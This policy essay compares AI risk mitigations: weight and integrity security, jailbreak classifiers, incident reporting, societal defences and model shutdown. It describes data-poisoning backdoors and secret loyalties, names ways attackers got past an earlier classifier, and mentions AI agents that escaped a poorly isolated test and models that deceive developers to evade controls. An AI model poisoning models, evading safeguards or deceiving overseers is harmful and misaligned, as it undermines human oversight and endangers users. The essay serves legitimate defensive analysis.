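People who disagree about Anthropic's decision often disagree about H. Karnofsky expects that if Anthropic paused alone, less cautious competitors would welcome the news and find it easier to recruit. He thinks most observers would dismiss the warning as alarmism, because tests can rarely prove at present that a model is safe or that it is dangerous. GovAI is more hopeful that a pause would be a credible signal and could prompt collective action. Anyone who thinks a pause would reduce risk overall should regard H as negative, and should therefore think the promise is worth making however unlikely the target is to be met.

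Critics reply that people should have known p was low without an experiment. Attackers have had the advantage in computer security for decades, and hardly any large organisation has kept out a determined state. One critic recalls saying this repeatedly to Anthropic employees, who answered that the company was on course to resist state hackers and would pause if it failed. According to this critic, people outside the company were also misled by the promise. Some who wanted the United States to stay ahead of China supported faster development because they believed the weights would be safe, when China could have stolen the results.

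In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin recalled pressing an Anthropic researcher on this point a year earlier, because he did not expect security against a state like China to be ready within a couple of years. Karnofsky admits that he had also thought it unachievable if very powerful AI came soon. He had expected companies to reject targets they couldn't meet, but thought it useful to agree on the goal anyway. He did not expect people to treat the policies as binding promises that a company could hardly revise.

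This concedes most of the critics' factual claim, so the remaining question is whether Anthropic broke its word. The old policy allowed the company to revise it, and a footnote allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. But GovAI says that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct that impression. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that the company broke promises people had relied on and so made future coordination harder, although it was right to admit this in advance.

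GovAI's researchers also disliked the change at first, mainly because it dropped the pause pledge, but they later became more positive. In their view, Anthropic could keep the pledge and actually pause, keep it and use the footnote when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last option to a promise the company would not keep. They still worry that other developers will weaken their own policies without publishing as much in return.

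Their most useful suggestion is that Anthropic could promise a minimum amount of staff or money for its safety goals. The company could keep this promise even if a goal turned out to be impossible, which was not true of the old pledge. But the promise is also easier to keep without achieving anything, since a large security team can still leave the weights exposed. The company would therefore have to publish evidence of progress as well.

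The delay in November 2026 shows that a company may slow down without having promised to. Anthropic delayed training even though Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. But a six-week delay is short compared with the years that security against states might have required. Anthropic also decides for itself when the work is good enough, and *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that no outsider saw the original schedule or can check when training starts.

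### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

That complaint reflects a side effect of security. Much of the information outsiders need to judge whether a developer is careful would also help a thief. When Anthropic published its planned controls in 2024, it kept the descriptions general to avoid weakening its defences. Its Risk Reports, published every three to six months, also leave out some material. The company lists legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy as possible reasons.

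Some of these omissions are necessary, but readers can't tell whether a detail was left out because it would help an attacker or because it would embarrass the company. GovAI notes that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if a model is extremely capable and the company considers the report significantly redacted. A developer could therefore use security to protect itself from criticism. This would make threats from misaligned models worse, because fewer people would be looking for faults.

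One answer is a law Amodei has proposed, which would place independent evaluators inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Each evaluator could steal the weights, but the added risk is small. If we are 98 percent confident that each person won't leak the weights, as Nevo assumes, adding two evaluators to ten people who can read them raises the chance of a leak from 18 percent to about 22 percent. Evaluators rarely need to read the weights, because they can test a model through the same restricted interface that researchers use. They do need records, internal messages and early versions of the model, which Anthropic could provide without weakening a limit on outbound data.

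Secrecy about algorithmic insights is harder to reconcile with scrutiny. To judge whether a model could have hidden aims, an evaluator may need to know how the company trained it, but a single sentence about the training might give away a valuable method. This is another reason to concentrate on the weights, as Brundage suggested, rather than try to keep everything secret.

### Who ends up with the power

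Security that stops rivals from stealing a model also preserves the owner's advantage. In the 2025 interview, Karnofsky said the danger he cared about most was a concentration of power in which AI systems or malicious people became stronger than the rest of the world combined. If weight security made that outcome much more likely, it would fail the fifth premise for him, no matter how well it worked against terrorists.

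But poor security is a bad way to share power. The thieves most likely to succeed are leading states and skilled criminals, so poor security would give power to them, not to the public. Theft may also do nothing to weaken a company that is abusing its position, since the company would still have its own copy of the weights.

The cost of security is a more convincing reason for concern. Isolated networks and shielded buildings are mostly fixed costs, which a large company can spread over far more revenue than a small one. If governments required SL4 of every developer, some smaller competitors would have to leave the market or rent secure facilities from a larger company. A rule that applied only to highly capable models would limit this effect, because few small companies train them.

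Governments could gain influence too. RAND expects developers to need help from national security agencies to reach SL5. An agency that vets a company's staff and designs its buildings will probably want a say in what the company does, and it might also want access to the model. The assistance would have to come with public rules about who may use the model and for what.

Good security can also restrain the people in charge. thezvi approves of Anthropic's current recommendation that the whole industry protect against insiders, including the chief executive. Even if leaders acting together could get round such protections, their plot would need more people, so outsiders would be more likely to learn of it.

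A different worry is that protecting models against tampering would remove a reason not to race. Wiblin described a proposal in which China and the United States would hold back because each feared that the other had sabotaged its models. Karnofsky accepted that such fear could restrain them, but he thought it also very possible that frightened governments would go ahead anyway and rely on models that might be compromised. His answer seems right, because a military that relies on sabotaged AI endangers its own side as well as its enemies.

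### Defenders without models

In July 2026, more than 70 companies signed a letter in support of open weights. The Hugging Face incident that month gave them a strong example, because the company's investigators turned to an open-weight model after commercial models refused to help. If every developer had kept its weights secret, the investigators might have had no capable model to use.

The refusals came from safeguards on the commercial services, however, not from the security of the weights. A developer can guard its weights closely and still let a hospital or a software company use the model. It can also relax those safeguards for investigators whose identity it has checked. It has to make such arrangements before an emergency, because a company under attack can't wait a week for approval.

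Access through a service still has disadvantages for defenders. They may be unable to send private data to another company, and the provider can change or withdraw the model without their consent. Publishing the weights avoids these problems, but it also lets attackers remove the model's refusals, and the developer can't take the copies back. Publication helps more when defenders can act on what the model finds, for instance by repairing software within days, than when an attacker needs to succeed only once, as with a biological weapon.

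How much withholding a model's weights hurts defenders also depends on how far the model is ahead of those they can already use. Open-weight models have recently been about four months behind the best closed ones, so defenders without the newest weights can usually use a slightly older alternative. Their disadvantage is greatest just after a breakthrough, when an attacker might steal a model that most defenders can't use. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that Anthropic has postponed some launches because its safeguards against misuse were not strong enough. During such a delay, giving early access to the people who maintain widely used software could let them fix vulnerabilities before anyone exploits them.

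The case for open weights is therefore strongest against a law that would ban publishing any capable model, including one whose abilities are already widely available. It is a much weaker objection to a developer that secures its own most dangerous model and lets vetted defenders use it.

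## Other mitigations judged by the same test

A developer has limited money and staff, so weight security competes with other measures that might help against unforeseen dangers. Five of these are protecting models from tampering, screening requests for dangerous topics, reporting incidents, strengthening society's own defences, and switching a model off quickly. They differ in how many threats they affect, how much they reduce the loss from each, whether they make any threat worse, and how much their value depends on a correct forecast.

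### Integrity security

Karnofsky's argument for integrity was that each company that protects its models from tampering adds to the supply of trustworthy ones. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes tampering as either sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, or subversion, which makes it work for the attacker. A subverted model may contain a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular phrase or situation, or it may have a secret loyalty, which is a lasting tendency to covertly advance somebody's interests.

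Theft requires getting a very large file out of the developer's network, whereas tampering can be done through small changes that arrive with any of the data the developer trains on. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, whether the model had 600 million weights or 13 billion. Someone who puts such documents on public websites never has to enter the company's network, and a limit on outbound data would not stop them.

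Filtering the data helps less than one might expect. An attacker who needs 250 malicious documents without a filter needs 25,000 if a filter catches 99 percent of them, and 250,000 if it catches 99.9 percent. A state could produce that many. Russia's Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites, has published millions of articles designed for AI companies' web crawlers. But Banerjee wrote in a blog post that he had found no good evidence that these articles had entered training data and changed how models behave. An attacker who relies on public websites can't control which pages a developer uses, and later training may remove the effect.

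Known cases are few and fairly mild. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher called Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1, and that this text let users get past the model's safeguards. According to Banerjee's post, something similar happened by accident with xAI's Grok 4, which had trained on so many of Pliny's published jailbreaks that including his name in a prompt switched off its safeguards.

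After training, a developer can use a simple check to detect whether an attacker has swapped in altered weights. The developer calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the weights file, and regularly confirms that the model serving customers still has the same one. This is much harder during training, when the weights change constantly, and it can't detect poison that was already in the data. By October 2026, Anthropic had a prototype that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights. While building it, the company began cryptographically signing all its internal traffic of model outputs, which exposed one rare, harmless fault. Nobody has yet shown that the system would catch a deliberate attack.

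A developer could also look for hidden loyalties in the finished model, but this seems to work badly. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen 2.5 to encourage users with extreme views to take harmful action that would favour one politician. They also trained the models to refuse in near misses, such as similar conversations about a different politician. The trained models showed the loyalty in about 70 percent of the intended conversations and in at most 1 percent of those about other politicians.

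Lamerton and Roger then questioned the models in five ways. They found nothing when they left out the politician's name, even when their questions used the kind of conversation that set off the behaviour. When they included the name, the best technique worked 17 percent of the time on one model and less on the others. An AI monitor that read samples of the training data picked out poisoned examples, though less precisely when they were mixed with more harmless data.

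This was an easy case for the monitor, because the poisoned examples openly encouraged extremism and made up at least 3 percent of the data. Banerjee and Aarne mention Phantom Transfer, an attack whose poisoned data gets past filters even when the defender knows exactly what the attack is meant to achieve. Controls on who may change the training data look more robust. A developer can require several people to approve each change and keep records that nobody can alter without having to guess whom a hidden loyalty might serve. These controls don't help with data that was poisoned before the company collected it.

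Banerjee and Aarne expect tampering attempts from states, insiders, misaligned AI systems and perhaps terrorists. They leave out most criminals, because tampering earns little compared with theft or ransom. Partial protection is therefore less valuable against tampering than it is for weights. Security that stops only criminals can provide much of the benefit of protecting weights, but it does little to prevent tampering.

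Integrity security offers some protection against abuse by a company's own leaders, which weight security does not. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends strict limits on access to the training process, including for executives. These limits make it harder to secretly train a loyalty into a model, though leaders could still openly misuse a model that hasn't been tampered with. Integrity security could also make this threat worse. If a company divides its data filters among separate teams so that no single team understands them all, the few people who see the whole system gain power.

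The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 required no tampering. The agents' behaviour came from ordinary training and a badly isolated test, so integrity security would not have prevented it unless its access controls happened to block the agents' route. The main drawbacks of integrity security are spending on storage and staff, and slower research. Banerjee and Aarne think the delays discourage companies from adopting many of the measures. But companies may have a commercial reason to adopt them. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that a developer able to prove its model had no backdoors could win customers from competitors that couldn't.

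### Classifiers for named topics

A jailbreak classifier is a smaller AI system that reads a user's exchange with a model and blocks it if the subject is forbidden. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that Anthropic built to block exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic writes rules about what is harmful, uses them to generate examples, and trains the classifier on those examples.

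An earlier version checked requests and answers separately. Attackers evaded it by scattering a request through harmless text, or by having the model answer in code words, so that neither the request nor the answer looked dangerous alone. The newer system reads each answer together with the request. To limit the computation this takes, a simple formula first checks the model's internal calculations for signs of a forbidden subject, and only suspicious exchanges go on to a classifier that needs more computation.

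The results are strong for the subjects it covers. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no tester found a method that got answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05 percent of exchanges, compared with 0.38 percent for the earlier system. On a hypothetical service with 100 million exchanges a day, it would still block 50,000 a day, probably most of them from honest users.

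Successful jailbreaks can also make the model's answers less accurate. Two jailbreaks that worked against the earlier system lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74 percent to 49 percent in one case and 32 percent in the other. An attacker who gets past the classifier may therefore get worse advice than the model could otherwise give, though Cunningham and colleagues expect people to find jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less.

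Hours of human effort are becoming a poor measure of safety, however. Anthropic says the automated method for finding jailbreaks that it completed in October did at least as well as the best human entry in all 24 comparisons on its biological weapons classifiers. The method took one or two days, while the human contests had lasted weeks or months. Anthropic can now find and fix faults sooner, but an attacker with a similar tool could find them sooner too. All these results come from the company that sells the model.

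None of this helps against a subject that the rules leave out, so a weapons classifier is worth much less if weapons turn out not to be the main danger. The classifier is narrow, strong where it applies, and dependent on a forecast, which makes it close to the opposite of weight security on those three properties.

But a developer can extend a classifier quickly, which partly makes up for not foreseeing a threat. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less than three weeks later the company had a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases. By comparison, RAND estimated that reaching SL3 would take 6 to 12 months. A developer can therefore wait for evidence of a danger before extending a classifier, provided someone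 notices the danger before it does much harm. Securing a data centre takes too long for that. Extending a classifier to a completely new subject would probably take longer than extending it to a new technique within a familiar one.

Honest users bear much of the burden. The June classifier blocked more routine programming requests, and commercial safeguards hindered Hugging Face's investigators in July. Developers can reduce this burden later. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports an update that cut the number of biology questions sent to a weaker model by about 85 percent. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports 60 percent fewer false alarms in cybersecurity, though some of that reduction came from now letting users search for vulnerabilities rather than from telling honest and malicious requests apart more accurately.

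### Reports, audits and whistleblowers

Someone has to notice an unforeseen danger before anyone can respond to it. California's SB 53, a law in force since January 2026, is meant to make AI companies disclose information about such dangers. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also forbids retaliation against employees responsible for managing these risks who report a serious danger, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous channel for raising concerns.

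The definition of a critical safety incident limits how much the law can reveal. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as deaths or injuries that result from loss of control or from someone stealing or altering the weights. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It doesn't cover weight theft that has not yet hurt anyone, though other developers would badly want to know about it. The break-in at Hugging Face caused no known injuries, so it would probably count only as deception, and lawyers could dispute that.

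Anthropic (2026) proposes a policy with a similar definition of catastrophic risk. The policy would cover large developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, a tenth of California's threshold.

Shared reports are valuable because one company's accident can warn the others. Suppose each of five companies has a 20 percent chance per year of noticing a certain danger in its own work. If they share what they learn, each company's chance of a warning rises from 20 percent to the chance that at least one of them notices, which is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. If half of all warnings lead to effective action, the chance that a company is protected rises from 10 to about 34 percent. These figures assume that the companies' discoveries are independent, but companies with similar methods may well overlook the same things.

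SB 53 provides only some of this sharing. California exempts incident reports from public records requests, which keeps useful details from attackers but also from other developers. From 2027, the state's emergency office will publish combined, anonymised information once a year, which is slow when open-weight models catch up in four months. Banerjee and Aarne propose a centre through which developers and security agencies could exchange warnings directly.

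Outside auditors can find what a developer missed or misunderstood. METR's investigation of the July incident corrected OpenAI's first explanation of the agents' goals. Outsiders have also noticed odd loyalties. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a widely available model that regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some political questions. Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that auditors also need the training data, because just questioning the model may reveal nothing. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments could pay for evaluators inside AI companies, give them enough access and protect their independence.

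Whistleblowers are useful when managers know about a danger and prefer not to act. SB 53's special protection for whistleblowers covers only staff whose work involves such dangers, so an engineer who maintains a server and sees strange messages on it might have to rely on other laws.

Reporting is among the broadest of the five measures and depends little on a forecast, but it doesn't directly prevent harm. OpenAI's staff, for example, had several warnings before July and let the tests continue. The cost is mainly for lawyers, investigators and management time, and is small compared with that of an isolated data centre. Reports could make theft easier if they describe weaknesses before the company fixes them, so the recipients need good security too.

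### Defences that work whatever the source

Some protections don't involve AI models at all. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that natural pandemics have a long record of causing catastrophes while bioweapons have essentially none, and that it is especially hard to think of ways to stop a biological attack. Measures that work against any pathogen avoid part of this difficulty because they don't require predicting which pathogen will appear or who will release it.

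Air cleaning is a good example. A filter catches particles according to their physical properties, so it works on a natural virus and on one that somebody built with a model's help. In a room where the air mixes well, the concentration of airborne virus settles at roughly:

C = E / (V × a)

Here E is the amount of virus that infected people release per hour, V is the volume of the room, and a is the number of times per hour that ventilation and filters replace or clean all the air. Raising a from 2 to 6 cuts the concentration by two thirds. In a classroom of 200 cubic metres, this takes an extra 800 cubic metres of clean air per hour, which two or three portable filters can supply at a few hundred dollars each. Equipping a million rooms at $600 each would cost $600 million, before electricity and replacement filters.

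At Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge, researchers found the virus that causes COVID-19 in the air of a ward on all five days of testing before they switched on air filters, and on none of the five days while the filters ran. Cleaner air doesn't guarantee fewer infections, since people also catch diseases at close range and in other places. But the potential losses are so large that even a small effect would justify the filters. If a pandemic costing $10 trillion has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $100 billion a year. Filters costing $600 million would pay for themselves by reducing one year's expected loss by 0.6 percent.

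Protective equipment also helps against many threats. An N95 mask must filter at least 95 percent of very small test particles. A reusable respirator costs tens of dollars and can last for years, and ten million of them at $30 each would cost $300 million. Masks and respirators protect only people who have them, wear them and get a good fit, so governments have to distribute them and train essential workers before an outbreak.

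Wastewater testing can give an early warning. In 2022, British health officials found poliovirus in London's sewage and offered children extra vaccine doses, although no one in the city had been reported paralysed. But those officials were testing for polio, and a test for one virus, like a classifier for one topic, can miss other threats. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample can also reveal an unfamiliar virus. It costs more, because most of that material comes from bacteria and other harmless sources, and analysts have to recognise which unfamiliar sequences matter. As with an incident report, someone then has to act on the result for it to protect anyone.

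Faster software patching is the closest equivalent for cyberattacks. Microsoft released a patch for one of the main flaws behind the NotPetya attack more than three months before it caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. Prompt installation would have closed an easy route into many networks, although NotPetya could also spread using passwords it collected from infected machines. Hospitals and factories often delay updates because they have to test them and can't stop their equipment at will, so the main expense is staff time and interrupted work. Publishing a patch can also increase the risk to people who install it late, because attackers can study it to find the flaw.

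These defences work against natural outbreaks, criminals, states and misaligned AI, but only if the harm is an infection or an attack on software. They don't protect against mass persuasion or a company that uses AI to seize power. Air cleaning and quick software repairs would still be worthwhile if AI turned out to pose no danger, so their value depends less on forecasts about AI than the value of any other measure here.

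### Switching a model off

A developer that can withdraw a model within hours doesn't need to predict the reason for withdrawing it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, on June 9, 2026. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, it received a government order to stop all foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic announced the same day that it was removing access for everyone (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). It later explained that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

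On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the group included more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout.

The episode shows that a company can quickly shut down a very widely used model. It is much weaker evidence that the shutdown made anyone safer. The government feared that hostile users could get past the safeguards, but Anthropic says the order gave no details. The company found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in these findings,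 but if they are correct, an attacker lost very little when Fable 5 went offline.

A regulator or developer could decide whether to suspend a model by comparing the daily harm and benefit. Let q be the probability that the danger is real, D the harm that one day's suspension would then prevent, and B the benefit that users lose in a day. Suspension is worthwhile if:

q × D > B

With a B of $20 million and a D of $1 billion, q only has to be above 2 percent to justify a suspension. But D includes only harm that people couldn't do with another model. If weaker models are just as useful to the attacker, D is close to zero, and even complete certainty about the jailbreak wouldn't justify one. More precise controls would reduce B. If Anthropic had known who its customers were, it could have left most Americans connected.

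Such a switch also gives power to whoever controls it. Bove notes that the Department of Defense had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. A government could threaten a shutdown to punish a company or force it to cooperate. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models but wants a transparent legal process with technical standards. The issue extends beyond Anthropic. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI had also been asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

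Practice matters because developers may forget some of the copies they are running. When OpenAI locked down its models after the Hugging Face attack, it overlooked a related checkpoint for six days. A drill could reveal such gaps, confirm who has authority to act at night, and check that hospitals and other important customers have a substitute. This preparation is much less disruptive than an unnecessary shutdown.

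### Six measures side by side

The times and costs below are rough, since developers publish little about either.

| Measure | Threats it covers | What it misses | Time to build | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight security | Misuse of a stolen model; rivals who catch up by theft; a model that copies itself out | Jailbreaks; distillation; harm from a model inside the company | 6 to 12 months for SL3; years for SL5 | Security staff and slower research; perhaps a third of the budget for SL5, by Ladish's guess |
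| Integrity security | Sabotage, backdoors and secret loyalties | Theft; misuse of a sound model; misalignment from ordinary training | Probably months for basic controls; unknown for reliable detection of poisoned data | Security staff, storage and slower research |
| Topic classifiers | Named dangers on the developer's own service | Unnamed dangers; stolen or published models | Weeks for a new technique; probably longer for a new topic | Computing power and blocked requests from honest users |
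| Reports, audits and whistleblower protection | Any danger that someone notices and reports | Dangers nobody notices; warnings nobody acts on | Months for a company's own system; often years for a law | Lawyers, investigators and management time |
| Defences in society | Outbreaks and attacks on software, whatever their source | Other kinds of harm, such as persuasion or seizure of power | Days for one room or repair; years for a whole country | Hundreds of dollars per room for air filters; staff time and interruptions for repairs |
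| Rapid restriction | Any recognised danger from a model the developer controls | Stolen or published copies; harm before the alarm | Probably weeks to prepare; hours to use | Little until someone uses it; then lost service for every affected user |

Weight security is distinctive because it keeps other protections working, though some measures in the table are broader and some depend less on forecasts. A stolen copy of a model runs without the developer's classifiers, and the developer can't switch it off. The main protections that don't rely on weight security are defences in society, such as air filters and patched software, which work just as well after a theft.

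Other combinations of mitigations also help. A company can use another company's report to decide when to restrict its own model, and a list of every running copy of a model helps with both shutting it down and guarding its weights. Integrity security protects classifiers from sabotage and makes it harder to plant a password that removes a model's refusals. Banerjee considers such a password much more dangerous in very capable models.

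Weight security and integrity security share many controls, such as restricted access, approval by several people and reliable logs, so a developer should build those before it specialises. After that, the two compete for the same engineers. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that demand for security specialists far exceeded supply. In May 2026, Anthropic postponed a deadline for its most ambitious security projects from the middle of that month to the end of September so that it could use the same resources for many smaller improvements across the company. It broadly met the new deadline for prototypes of a highly secure research environment and of its check on model outputs, but did little on the physical security of that environment. Classifiers also draw on the company's researchers. In the month before Fable 5's release, Anthropic doubled the staff working on its cyber safeguards by transferring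 people from other teams.

Reporting needs relatively few engineers, and air filters need none of the developer's staff, so governments can pay for both without slowing work to secure the weights. Software repair is harder to separate from that work, since the people who can fix a vulnerable program quickly are often the ones AI companies want to hire.
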